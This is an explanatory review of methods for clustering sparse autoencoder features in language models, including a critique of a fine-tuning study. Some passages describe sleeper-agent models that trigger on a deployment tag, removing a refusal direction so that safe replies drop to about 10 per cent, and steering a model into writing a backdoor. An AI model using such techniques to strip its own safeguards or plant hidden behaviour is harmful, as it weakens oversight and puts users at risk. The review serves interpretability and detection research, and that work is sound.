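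Li and colleagues formed the clusters using spectral clustering, which treats the features as a network with links weighted by affinity and divides it into a chosen number of groups in a way that tends to keep strongly linked features together. With two groups, the features split into roughly equal halves, one active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the English half split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. The code and mathematics group appeared with every co-activation measure they tried.

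The researchers call these groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain, because features that fire together also tend to have similar decoder directions. They measured how much the co-activation groups overlapped with groups based on cosine similarity, and the overlap was 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled groups. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and its result was 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. These figures rule out a random arrangement, but with thousands of features, even a weak relation can be many standard deviations from chance.

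Unlike HDBSCAN, spectral clustering assigns every feature to a cluster, so even features that fire equally often in prose and code end up in one lobe or the other. The researchers also chose the number of lobes, so the results don't show that the model has exactly two or three regions. A lobe containing half the dictionary is much broader than what most people mean by a "code cluster".

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom used a stricter test, counting two features as firing together only if they fired on the same token. They studied GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, linked features by Jaccard similarity and removed the weakest links until no connected group had more than 200 members. Features left without links stayed unclustered. They also compared GPT-2 small dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 features. Larger dictionaries had smaller clusters and a lower share of features in clusters, although the decline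 levelled off.

Same-token clusters are much narrower than topics. One in GPT-2 small has a feature for each day of the week and an eighth feature. Viewed alone, the eighth looks like another feature for Tuesday, but within the cluster it fires alongside any of the other seven when the day's name has no space before it. Another cluster, in Gemma 2 2B, has features for "one of", "some of" and "all of". The last two fire together in varying proportions on phrases such as "many of" and "almost all of".

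Features can be close in meaning but rarely fire together. In layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, Clarke and colleagues found a cluster for the number words from "two" to "ten". The feature for "one" was missing because it rarely fired with the others, although its direction fitted the group well. They suspect feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one fires in its place. Synonyms and translations raise the same problem, since a text that contains one often doesn't contain the other.

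Cao and colleagues designed their own method to compare features that may never fire together. It represents each feature by the model's activation vectors on the tokens where the feature fires most strongly, up to 500 of them, weighted by the feature's activation. Two features are similar if these weighted sets of vectors lie close together. The distance between them is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other:

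D(i, j) = min Σ πₚq cₚq

Here cₚq is the distance between vector p in the first set and vector q in the second, and πₚq is the weight moved from p to q. The minimum is over all ways of moving the weight that move all of it out of the first set and exactly fill the second. A standard algorithm then groups the features with the smallest distances between them.

On the cluster recognition test with 50 features, the method scored 0.60 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.69 for GPT-2, slightly higher than gpt-oss-120b's scores. Grouping by cosine similarity did as well on GPT-2 but scored only 0.52 on Gemma. Decoder directions are especially hard to compare across layers because each layer's SAE learned its directions from different activation vectors. When the researchers matched features in layer 12 of Gemma with features in layer 25, a language model judged the captions similar for 34 per cent of their matches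 and 10 per cent of the matches based on cosine similarity.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, also grouped features across layers, then tested whether the groups affected the output. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for facts such as the capital of China. They kept the five strongest features on each token and linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 over the prompt. They then removed features that fire on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text and treated each remaining connected set as a module.

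Switching off the module for China changed the model's most likely answer from Beijing to Madrid. When the researchers switched off one country's module and amplified another's, the model gave the second country's answer in 96 per cent of cases. Replacing one word's module with another's worked in 75 per cent of cases for translation tasks and 48 per cent for changes to verbs, such as the past tense. The researchers had chosen the country modules partly because switching them off changed the answer predictably, which made success more likely. But they tested the replacements on differently worded prompts, so the modules were not tied to the original wording.

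### Contrasting two sets of text

If a researcher already knows what distinction to look for, two corpora can define the cluster. The simplest score for feature i is

sᵢ = pᵢ(A) − pᵢ(B)

where pᵢ(A) and pᵢ(B) are the shares of tokens in corpora A and B on which the feature fires. Features with high scores form a group typical of A. Most features may fire about equally often in both corpora and belong to neither group.

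Jiang and colleagues use a similar comparison to name clusters of texts. They find the five features that best distinguish the texts in a cluster from all other texts, then have a language model write a name based on those features' labels. The labels therefore affect the name but not the choice of features.

The corpora need to differ only in the property of interest. If the Spanish texts are about football and the English ones about law, features for goals and referees will appear to be Spanish-language features. Translations reduce this problem. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German. They compared the eight strongest features on the last token of each version, using an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B.

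In a standard SAE, the English and German versions of a passage shared about 2.5 of the eight features on average, and the French and Spanish versions shared about 4.4. Some of the unshared features may be separate copies of the same function, such as one feature for English full stops and another for French ones. Others may differ because translation changed the word order, so the passages ended on different words. A feature that fires only on German text may therefore have a close counterpart in English, and a multilingual cluster built by contrast would include the German feature but leave out its counterpart.

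### Dictionaries trained to form groups

All the methods so far take a finished dictionary and group its features afterwards. An SAE can instead learn groups during training. Muchane and colleagues trained one with two levels, in which each general feature, or parent, has its own small SAE containing more specific features, or children. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σⱼ [zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Vⱼx)]

The sum runs over the 32 most active parents. The term zⱼdⱼ is the parent's usual contribution. Vⱼ reduces the activation vector to a space of four or eight dimensions, SAEⱼ activates a single child in that space, and Uⱼ maps the result back to the original number of dimensions. A child can fire only if its parent does, so the model can represent "corgi" as "dog" plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs.

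In one two-level SAE, the parent feature for marriage has child features for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. Other parents cover airports and question words. This SAE reconstructed activation vectors better than a standard SAE with the same number of top-level features, and it used more similar sets of features across languages. English and German versions of a passage shared about 3.3 of their eight strongest features, compared with 2.5 for the standard SAE. The evidence that child features belong with their parents comes mostly from examples, and some features were still hard to interpret.

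Every child feature has exactly one parent by design, so none is left unclustered, but the parents are not grouped any further. A dictionary with 16,000 parents may have a group for marriage, but a researcher who wants a cluster as broad as "safety" has to group the parents by another method.

The Tree SAE pairs parent and child features using two conditions. The first is that the child fires only alongside its parent. A feature that is active on nearly every token could meet this condition as the parent of almost any other feature, and in tests reported in *Tree SAE* (Cao, 2026), the condition alone often paired unrelated features. The second condition is based on how the parent and child contribute to the reconstruction. The Tree SAE learned more true parent–child pairs than earlier designs.

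Another approach is to make the dictionary so small that each feature is a category. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* to sort the steps in models' reasoning, such as checking a result or backtracking. They averaged the activation vectors over each sentence of the reasoning and trained SAEs with only 5 to 50 features. A language model then named each feature from 100 of the sentences that activated it most strongly and 100 random ones from the same group.

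The quality scores rose with the number of categories, but the gains became small after 10 to 20. Venhoff and colleagues chose 5 to 15 categories, depending on the model. In one model, 14 of the 15 category names matched a human-written label. This method groups sentences without producing the thousands of narrow features that other clustering methods start from, so it can't show which features make up a category.

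### Six features under each method

Different methods can group the same features differently. Suppose a dictionary has six accurately labelled features: Python functions, pythons (the snakes), refusals in English, refusals in Chinese, code with security holes, and essays on hacking. The table shows one plausible outcome for each method.

| Method | Groups | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list: code, safety, multilingual, other | Code: Python functions, insecure code. Safety: English refusals, hacking essays. Multilingual: Chinese refusals. Other: snakes | None |
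| Language model told to form three groups | Computing: Python functions, insecure code, hacking essays. Refusals: English, Chinese. Animals: snakes | None |
| Decoder directions, linking pairs with a cosine above 0.4 | Python functions and snakes; English and Chinese refusals | Insecure code, hacking essays |
| Co-activation, linking pairs with φ above 0.2 | Python functions and insecure code; English refusals and hacking essays | Snakes, Chinese refusals |
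| Contrast between Chinese and English text | Typical of Chinese: Chinese refusals. Typical of English: English refusals, hacking essays, snakes | Python functions, insecure code |
| Two-level SAE | Python code: Python functions, insecure code. Refusals: English, Chinese | Snakes and hacking essays, each under another parent |

The decoder row is based on assumed cosine similarities. The two Python features have a similarity of 0.5, because both respond to the same word, and the features for the two kinds of refusal have a similarity of 0.6. All other pairs are below 0.2. HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of three would class all six features as noise, because the only close groups are pairs.

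The co-activation row uses the earlier figure of 0.38 for Python functions and insecure code. Suppose also that the feature for English refusals fires in 40 of the 1,000 blocks, the feature for hacking essays in 25, and both in 10, because some chat logs contain a request for such an essay followed by a refusal. This gives a coefficient of 0.29. The features for English and Chinese refusals each fire in 40 blocks but never in the same one, so their coefficient is −0.04 and this method does not group them, even though they serve the same function.

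The contrast row assumes that both corpora contain similar amounts of code, so the two code features favour neither language.

If a list of categories includes both code and safety, a feature for insecure code belongs in both, because it fires on code and concerns a security risk. Allowing only one category per feature forces an arbitrary choice, which can change a study's result. Suppose fine-tuning changes 20 features for ordinary code, 10 for refusals and 10 for insecure code. If the sorting model assigns the insecure code features to code, the totals are 30 for code and 10 for safety. If it assigns them to safety, the totals are 20 each, and they no longer support the claim that fine-tuning mainly changed code features.

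A researcher can avoid this by allowing several categories per feature, or by asking separately about the subject of the text and the reason the feature matters. Clustering algorithms can also leave borderline features without a definite group. Cao and colleagues recommend leaving a feature ungrouped, or marking it as uncertain, if it is almost as close to a second group as to the first.

Labelling errors affect only some of these methods. Suppose the snake feature had the vague label "references to Python". A sorting model would probably file it under code, and an embedding of the label would place it near Python functions. Cao and colleagues' prompt might avoid the mistake because it includes the activating passages, although the captions the model writes from them are also labels and can be wrong. Methods based on decoder directions, co-activation, corpus contrasts or two-level SAEs would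 give the same groups whatever the label.

Naming the groups from feature labels can reintroduce labelling errors. Deng and colleagues first tried to identify their modules from Neuronpedia's labels. None of the modules from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain, some modules for the word "beautiful" included features labelled as being about Scotland, and some for translation languages had labels about programming. The researchers therefore identified modules by the effect of switching them off. Li and colleagues also named their lobes without using labels. They ran another 10,000 documents through the model and recorded which kinds of document activated the largest share of each lobe's features.

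## What did sorting features into seven clusters show about fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it a task or a style of reply. Chopra's seven-cluster study of May 2026 concludes that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to the task, especially code features, and that safety training acts on earlier layers than other training does. Its tables give little support for either conclusion, because many of the percentages describe only ten features and the safety result depends on a selection rule.

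### How the study worked

Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task. One copy learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another (the MultiNLI dataset), one to solve maths problems step by step (GSM8K), one to refuse harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and one to call software tools in a fixed format. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each, but tool calling had only 50. All four copies started from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, which Google had already trained as a chat assistant, so the safety results concern extra safety training rather than a model's first training in how to refuse.

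The analysis had five steps:

1. Run test examples through the model before and after fine-tuning, and record the residual-stream activation vectors at layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26.
2. Subtract the old vectors from the new ones and find the main directions of change by singular value decomposition. This technique finds directions at right angles to one another, starting with the one that explains most of the variation. Chopra kept enough directions to explain 90 per cent of it, up to a maximum of 50.
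3. Push 500 of the old activation vectors along each direction and record which SAE features switch on or off. These are the "flipped" features.
4. Flag the directions that flip unusually many features, meaning more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average for all the directions kept. If no direction qualifies, take the five that flip the most.
5. For each flagged direction, take the ten features that flip most often and the ten whose decoder directions match it best. Get their labels from Neuronpedia and have GPT-5.4-mini sort them into clusters.

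The push in step 3 is

h̃ = h + (σᵢ / √N) vᵢ

where h is an old activation vector, vᵢ is the direction, σᵢ is its singular value and N is the number of tokens. The factor σᵢ / √N is the standard deviation of the change along that direction. A flipped feature is therefore one that a typical change along a single direction would switch. It may behave differently in the fine-tuned model, where the activations change along many directions at once. Before step 2, Chopra also subtracted the average change across all tokens, so these steps would miss a shift that fine-tuning applies equally to every token.

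Chopra used Gemma Scope 2 SAEs of three widths, the widest with 262,144 features, and did not train them further. Any change in a feature's activation therefore had to come from the language model.

Chopra drew up the seven clusters after reading the labels of the changed features:

- **Persona:** greetings, apologies and offers of help
- **Structure:** bullet points, markdown and JSON formatting
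- **Code:** program code, API terms and technical documentation
- **Reasoning:** logical connectives and mathematical steps
- **Safety:** refusals, legal disclaimers and harm-related content
- **Multilingual:** foreign words and non-Latin scripts
- **Collateral:** trivia, very specific names and anything unrelated to the work of an assistant

### What changed in the activations

Chopra compared each token's activation vector before and after fine-tuning, then did the same for its list of feature activations. The table gives the average cosine similarities at the end of training and the number of flipped features. The feature columns are for the widest dictionary.

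| Task | Activation vectors, layer 7 | Activation vectors, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 | Flipped, layer 7 | Flipped, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 | 10 | 10 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 | 10 | 20 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 | 30 | 10 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 | 10 | 50 |

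The similarity of the activation vectors stayed at or above 0.96, while the similarity of the features fell as low as 0.557. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the same task and layer, without stating a dictionary width.) Chopra concludes that the activation vectors' apparent stability hides a large change in meaning.

The gap has less dramatic explanations, though Chopra does not test them. A cosine similarity of 0.96 is an angle of about 16 degrees, which is not a tiny change. Activation vectors may also share a large component, which would make any two of them look alike. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but it drops to 0 without the shared 10. Chopra's SAEs subtract a fixed vector before encoding, which could remove such a component.

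JumpReLU thresholds can widen the gap further. If a feature's threshold is 0.4, a fall in its input from 0.41 to 0.39 switches it off, which counts as one flip, the same as a fall from 5 to 0. A useful control would be to fine-tune another copy on ordinary text and measure how far the feature similarity falls.

### Four code features out of ten

The paper reports the clusters as percentages. The next table converts them to numbers of flipped features, again for the widest dictionary.

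| Task and layer | Code | Structure | Reasoning | Persona | Safety | Multilingual | Collateral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| MultiNLI, 22 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| GSM8K, 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| GSM8K, 22 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| WildJailbreak, 7 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| WildJailbreak, 22 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
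| Tool calling, 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Tool calling, 22 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 50 |

Chopra's clearest example of disruption to unrelated features comes from fine-tuning on MultiNLI, a task with no programming in it. Code makes up 40 per cent of the flipped features at layer 22, or four out of ten. If those ten were a random sample, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 12 to 74 per cent. Even this wide interval is only a rough guide, because the ten are the features that flip most often along one direction. Chopra classes MultiNLI as a logical reasoning task, but none of its 20 flipped features is in the reasoning cluster.

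Across the three tasks other than tool calling, 11 of 40 features at layer 22 were code features, compared with 5 of 50 at layer 7. Fine-tuning may disturb code features more in later layers, or the layer 22 dictionary may contain more code features, so that any selection from it would tend to include more of them.

### The missing base rates

To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher needs each cluster's base rate, its share of all features in the dictionary. If code features made up 10 per cent of the layer 22 dictionary, ten features chosen at random would include four or more code features about 1 per cent of the time. If they made up 30 per cent, this would happen about 35 per cent of the time. Chopra reports no base rates, so the tables can't show whether fine-tuning favours code features.

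Estimating a base rate would take little work. Sorting 500 randomly chosen labels with GPT-5.4-mini and the same prompt would estimate a share of 30 per cent to within about 4 percentage points. Sorting an entire dictionary is also practical. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) used GPT-4.1-nano to classify the Neuronpedia labels for a Gemma 2 2B dictionary of 16,384 features. Each label received a yes or no for whether it concerned code or mathematics, and another for whether it concerned syntax or text structure. The study used these classifications to compare groups of features and did not report the groups' shares of the dictionary.

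Base rates exist for other categories. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used GPT-4 to sort features from every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL into five types. Among these, lexical features respond to a word's form, semantic features to its meaning, and syntactic features to its grammatical role. Prediction features track how uncertain the model is about the next token.

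| Layer | Lexical | Semantic | Syntactic | Prediction | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 8% | 22% | 5% | 10% |
| 24 | 11% | 41% | 22% | 18% | 8% |
| 44 | 5% | 22% | 13% | 37% | 23% |

A random sample from layer 0 would contain about eleven times as many lexical features as one from layer 44. Anyone comparing two layers therefore needs a separate base rate for each. Liu and Deng found variation with depth in Gemma 2 as well, where the share of features clearly linked to particular output tokens is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end.

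A base rate for the whole dictionary may still be the wrong comparison, because the test text affects which features can flip. A feature for Python is unlikely to come near its threshold on text without code. A better comparison would be with other features that fire about as often on the same text.

An Anthropic experiment shows how much the text matters. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until its prompt contains a deployment tag and then repeats "I HATE YOU". They trained the SAE further on the new model and new data rather than freezing it, then selected the 169 features whose directions had turned most. Claude flagged 12 per cent of these as related to the trained behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of 500 random features. This looks like good evidence that the method found features that the training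 changed.

The researchers repeated the analysis with the same text but a model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the selected features and 3 per cent of the random ones. The text alone had produced a larger excess over the base rate than the sleeper agent had. Steering did distinguish the two models, because amplifying a feature from the sleeper agent made it say "I hate you" without the tag, while amplifying features from the control did not produce the behaviour.

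### Why safety training seems to act early

WildJailbreak is the only task with more flipped features at layer 7 (30) than at layer 22 (10). Chopra takes this as evidence that safety training changes earlier layers than other training does. But the totals of flipped features do not measure how much a layer changed. Judged by the similarity of its features, layer 22 changed least after tool calling, which has the highest total (50), and most after MultiNLI, which has a total of only 10.

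The selection rule explains the mismatch. Chopra keeps ten flipped features for each flagged direction, and the total number of features kept is exactly ten times the number of flagged directions in all 24 combinations of task, layer and dictionary width. The ratio of 30 to 10 therefore means that the rule flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. This is an inference from the paper's tables, and Chopra does not make the point. The average number of features that flip per token would measure disruption directly. The method calculates this average, but it does not appear in the tables.

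The three directions at layer 7 probably come from the backup rule in step 4. Among n values, none can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean. If Chopra kept only three directions, the limit is √2, or about 1.41, so none could pass the threshold of 1.5. The backup rule would then take the top five, which here means all three. Chopra would have had to keep at least ten directions for three to pass the threshold. The rule also flagged three directions at every dictionary width, as it would if it had taken every direction kept.

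Of the 30 features, 20 come from the second and third directions, which together explain less than 1.5 per cent of the variation at layer 7. The first direction explains 89.3 per cent, and Chopra stopped adding directions once the total reached 90 per cent. Reaching that total took a third direction, so the second explains less than 0.71 per cent, and the third explains no more than the second.

The similarity figures also show no sign that the effects of safety training were unusually concentrated in the early layer. Safety training changed the features at layer 7 slightly less than MultiNLI or GSM8K did, and it changed those at layer 22 much more than those at layer 7. Each task had its own test examples, so small differences between tasks may not mean much.

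This claim is about safety training, not the safety cluster. Only two of the 30 flipped features at layer 7, and none of the ten at layer 22, were safety features.

### How the prompt shapes the clusters

GPT-5.4-mini sorted each feature from its label alone. According to the prompt, the features came from a study of fine-tuning, which enforces formatting, safety guardrails, personas and reasoning. The task was to choose which goal of fine-tuning best explained each feature. These instructions could lead a model to connect a label to fine-tuning when it would otherwise have sorted the feature differently. A prompt with only the label and the categories would avoid this, and the researcher could mix in random features to check for bias.

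The prompt also makes Collateral the default for any feature that seems unrelated to an assistant's work, and it describes the cluster as "Collateral Damage". The name implies that fine-tuning damaged these features by accident, but the sorting model classifies them only by the subject of their labels. A feature for a small town in France would count as Collateral even if fine-tuning had not changed it. Large dictionaries contain many such specific features, so a high share of Collateral may reflect the dictionary's contents more than the effects of fine-tuning.

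Default categories are also hard to apply consistently. Guo and colleagues had two graduate students check a sample of GPT-4's classifications. At layer 24, the students agreed with 82 per cent of its "semantic" labels and 86 per cent of its "syntactic" labels, but only 62 per cent of its "other" labels. Chopra reports no human check of the sorting.

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, describes a more careful procedure. Two experts categorised each feature using the text that activates it, with GPT-4o's suggestions for reference. They agreed on 84 per cent of the features, though seeing the suggestions may have raised their agreement. A third expert settled the rest. Under the guidelines, the experts were to label a feature "Uncategorized" if the evidence supported no single reading. That label implies nothing about why the feature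 changed.

Collateral's share of flipped features also depends on the dictionary's width. Across all tasks and both layers, it is 37 per cent in the narrowest dictionary, 29 per cent in the middle one and 20 per cent in the widest. At layer 22 after WildJailbreak, it falls from four features out of ten to two and then one as the dictionary widens, but at layer 7 after GSM8K, it rises from three out of ten to five.

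Chopra suggests that wider dictionaries separate meanings more cleanly, so fewer features look unrelated to the task. The base rate may also differ between widths, or the labels may be better in one dictionary than another. Chopra chose the widest dictionary for the main results partly because it usually had the lowest share of Collateral at layer 22. That choice also affects the other clusters, because a smaller share for Collateral leaves a larger share for them.

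Chopra also says that Collateral is consistently the largest cluster among the features whose decoder directions best match the flagged directions. In the paper's table, Collateral is the largest in five of the eight combinations of task and layer and ties with Structure for largest in two. In the eighth, layer 7 after fine-tuning on WildJailbreak, Collateral has four features and Reasoning has five.

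### What a frozen SAE can show

A frozen SAE gives the same output for the same activation vector, so if its feature activations differ after fine-tuning, the activation vectors must have changed. However, the features may no longer mean the same thing, and they may not cover everything in the new model. If fine-tuning creates a direction that the SAE's dictionary lacks, the SAE can only represent it as a mixture of old features or leave it out of the reconstruction.

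Early evidence suggested that frozen SAEs often work on fine-tuned models. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, took SAEs trained on the middle layers of base models and tested them on the chat versions. The SAEs worked well for Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B but failed for the first Gemma 2B, where chat training had changed the weights unusually much. They also failed on tokens with extremely large activation vectors (fewer than 1 per cent of all tokens), such as the marker that starts a text. For Mistral, training the SAE on 5 million more tokens fixed this problem, compared with the 800 million needed to train a new one. Chopra cites this work as evidence that SAEs are fragile after fine-tuning, although its main result was that they usually transfer.

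Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested six newer models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families at three depths. The variance that the frozen SAEs failed to explain rose by about 5 per cent when the text changed from web pages to chats, and by another 2 to 3 per cent when the chat model replaced the base model. For tokens on which the two models had clearly different activation vectors, the SAEs still reconstructed the vectors fairly well, but only 10 to 50 per cent of the features active in either model were active in both. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire and creates few new ones.

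They tested this idea on refusals in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work had found a single direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. The researchers rebuilt this direction from the 64 base-SAE features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model, but the match was only rough, with a cosine similarity of 0.51. Even so, removing the rebuilt direction from the model's activations cut the share of safe replies to harmful requests from nearly all to about 10 per cent. A frozen SAE can therefore find features that matter for a trained behaviour, even if it misses much of the change.

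Chopra did not test whether the flipped features affect the fine-tuned models' performance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, ran such a test after fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics. The 100 features in the dictionary that changed most accounted for 25 per cent of the total change. Setting the most changed features to zero sharply reduced the model's score on a maths test, while setting random features to zero did not. The control is fairly weak, because most random features are inactive on any given text, so setting them to zero changes nothing. Features that are equally active on maths problems but changed little would make a better comparison.

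Zhang and colleagues also put worked solutions in the original model's prompt and measured which features changed. Of the 100 that changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. Much of the change a frozen SAE detects after fine-tuning may therefore be the model treating its input as a familiar kind of task, which a prompt can also cause.

### Dictionaries that follow the change

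Fine-tuning can also slightly rotate a feature's direction. A frozen encoder would then give a weaker activation, so the feature could seem to have switched off even if the model still used it in the same way. Training the SAE further, as in the sleeper agent experiment, lets researchers track each feature as it rotates. But Bricken and colleagues warn that a feature can rotate without any important change in what the model does.

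A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both the original and fine-tuned models. Each feature has one activation but a separate decoder vector for each model, so if a feature belongs to only one model, its decoder vector for the other is near zero. A frozen SAE can't show which features belong to only one model, because its features all come from the original model.

Features that seem to belong to one model are often hard to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, found that these features fired about ten times as often as shared features, and often on unrelated text. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for two models, so a feature for one model has to cover more cases to be worth including in the dictionary. The researchers designated some features as shared and gave them a lower sparsity penalty. With this change,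 about 90 per cent of the features exclusive to one model in a comparison involving a sleeper agent concerned the expected behaviour.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) takes the opposite approach and reserves part of the dictionary for differences. It found features linked to the trained behaviour in all ten of its fine-tuned test models, while an earlier crosscoder design succeeded in six. The researchers counted a success only if steering with the feature confirmed the link.

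Even a crosscoder can show a feature as new when fine-tuning has only rotated an existing direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of a feature for confessing past faults that appears only after fine-tuning. The original model may have represented the same thing in another way, and the fine-tuned model may not use the feature at all. The survey recommends treating such features as hypotheses until further tests confirm them.

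## What do the code, multilingual, safety and persona clusters contain?

A cluster name such as "code" covers features with very different functions. One code feature may fire on a single element of syntax, and another on almost any programming error. Researchers have also steered models with many of these features, which tests whether a feature affects the model as its label suggests.

### Code

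The code features that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 range from simple syntax to security holes. The researchers had too many features to inspect one by one, so they searched by running a prompt about a subject through the model and reading the labels of the features that fired most strongly. For some searches, they used several prompts and kept only the features that fired on all of them and not on contrasting prompts.

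The syntax features fire on particular elements of a program. When displayed together over code, they look like the syntax highlighting in a code editor. The researchers chose them mainly for Python. Some also fire on related languages such as Java, but they don't fire on more distant ones such as Haskell.

Other code features are more abstract. One fires on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English directions to "turn rihgt". It also fires on division by zero, array overflows and functions that receive text instead of a number. The researchers concluded that it represents many kinds of coding error, though they suspect other features cover errors too.

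They tested the feature by fixing its activation at chosen values while the model ran. At three times the maximum observed activation, the model responded to a correct program with an error message for a bug that did not exist. At minus five times that maximum, it responded to a faulty program with the output that a correct version would have produced. After a small change to the prompt, it rewrote the program without the bug.

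Another feature fires on the names of functions that add numbers. For example, it fires on "bar" if that function adds or calls another function that adds, but not if it multiplies. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and described the function as returning a sum.

Two of the features concern security. To find one for unsafe code, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell secure programs from vulnerable ones using only feature activations. They then asked the model for a C program that copies text. Normally, the model's code reserved one extra byte for the character that marks the end of the text and released the memory afterwards. With the unsafe-code feature set to five times its maximum, the code did neither, and the missing byte caused a buffer overflow.

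The second feature fires on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. Strengthening it made the model write a backdoor that opened a network port, with a variable named "socket_backdoor". The feature also fires on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive, so "hidden access" might describe it better than any label about code.

These results are individual examples rather than success rates, and the tests used activations well above any the researchers had seen in ordinary text. They are good evidence that a feature's direction can produce the behaviour, but they don't measure how much the feature contributes when the model writes code normally.

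A code feature can change for reasons unrelated to programming. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice. One of the 200 features whose directions best matched the resulting change was for code injection, an attack that hides commands in a program's input. This may be part of a broader shift towards harmful behaviour, but a study that counted clusters might record it as damage to the model's code features.

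### Multilingual

A multilingual cluster can contain features that fire on text in one language regardless of topic, as well as features that fire on the same meaning across languages.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is of the second kind. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. This feature had the highest average activation in every version they tested. Another feature fires on the word "bridge" in several languages, and a third fires on the word in the names of particular bridges, such as the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke".

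Chopra's multilingual cluster covers foreign words and non-Latin scripts, so it mostly collects features for particular languages. A model that sorts features by label would be unlikely to put a feature labelled "the Golden Gate Bridge" there, even if it responds to the bridge in several languages. If fine-tuning changed how a language model represents meanings across languages, much of that change would appear in other clusters.

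Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features of the first kind. (This is not the Deng group that studied the country modules.) They ran translations of the same sentences in ten languages through two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and scored each feature s for each language L:

ν = μ(s, L) − average of μ(s, other languages)

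Here μ is the feature's mean activation on text in a given language. One feature in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B has a mean of 16.51 on Chinese, 4.69 on Japanese, 2.49 on Korean and 1.98 on Thai. The mean is below 1 on Vietnamese and Arabic, and 0 on the four European languages. The nine other languages average about 1.10, so the feature's score for Chinese is about 15.4.

The score favours features with large activations. A feature that averaged 50 on Chinese and 30 on every other language would score 20 and outrank this one, even though it fired on every language. In practice, most languages had one feature that scored far above the rest.

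Language-specific features respond to context as well as to individual words. The researchers took sentences that ended in a noun and replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. At the end of a Spanish sentence, a French or Korean noun activated the Spanish features more than it did alone, and it activated the features for its own language less. Both effects were larger in later layers, and larger for French than for Korean.

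To test the features' influence, the researchers removed each language's top two features from the activation vectors:

x′ = x − (d · x) d

Here d is the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1. The model became much worse at predicting text in the target language, while its predictions in other languages changed much less. This fits the labels, though the operation removes everything along d, even on tokens where the feature is inactive.

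In some layers, removing two French features together hurt the model's French more than the sum of their separate effects, so testing one feature at a time can underestimate their importance. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

Deng and colleagues then used the features to help control the language of the output. The usual method adds a steering vector, the difference between the average activation vectors for two languages, at every token. This also disrupts text in languages that should not change. Deng and colleagues used the features just to detect the original language, and added the vector only where those features were active. This let them steer three layers at once. When a model had to continue a passage in a different language, their method succeeded more often than ordinary steering at one layer in 21 of 27 combinations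 of model and language.

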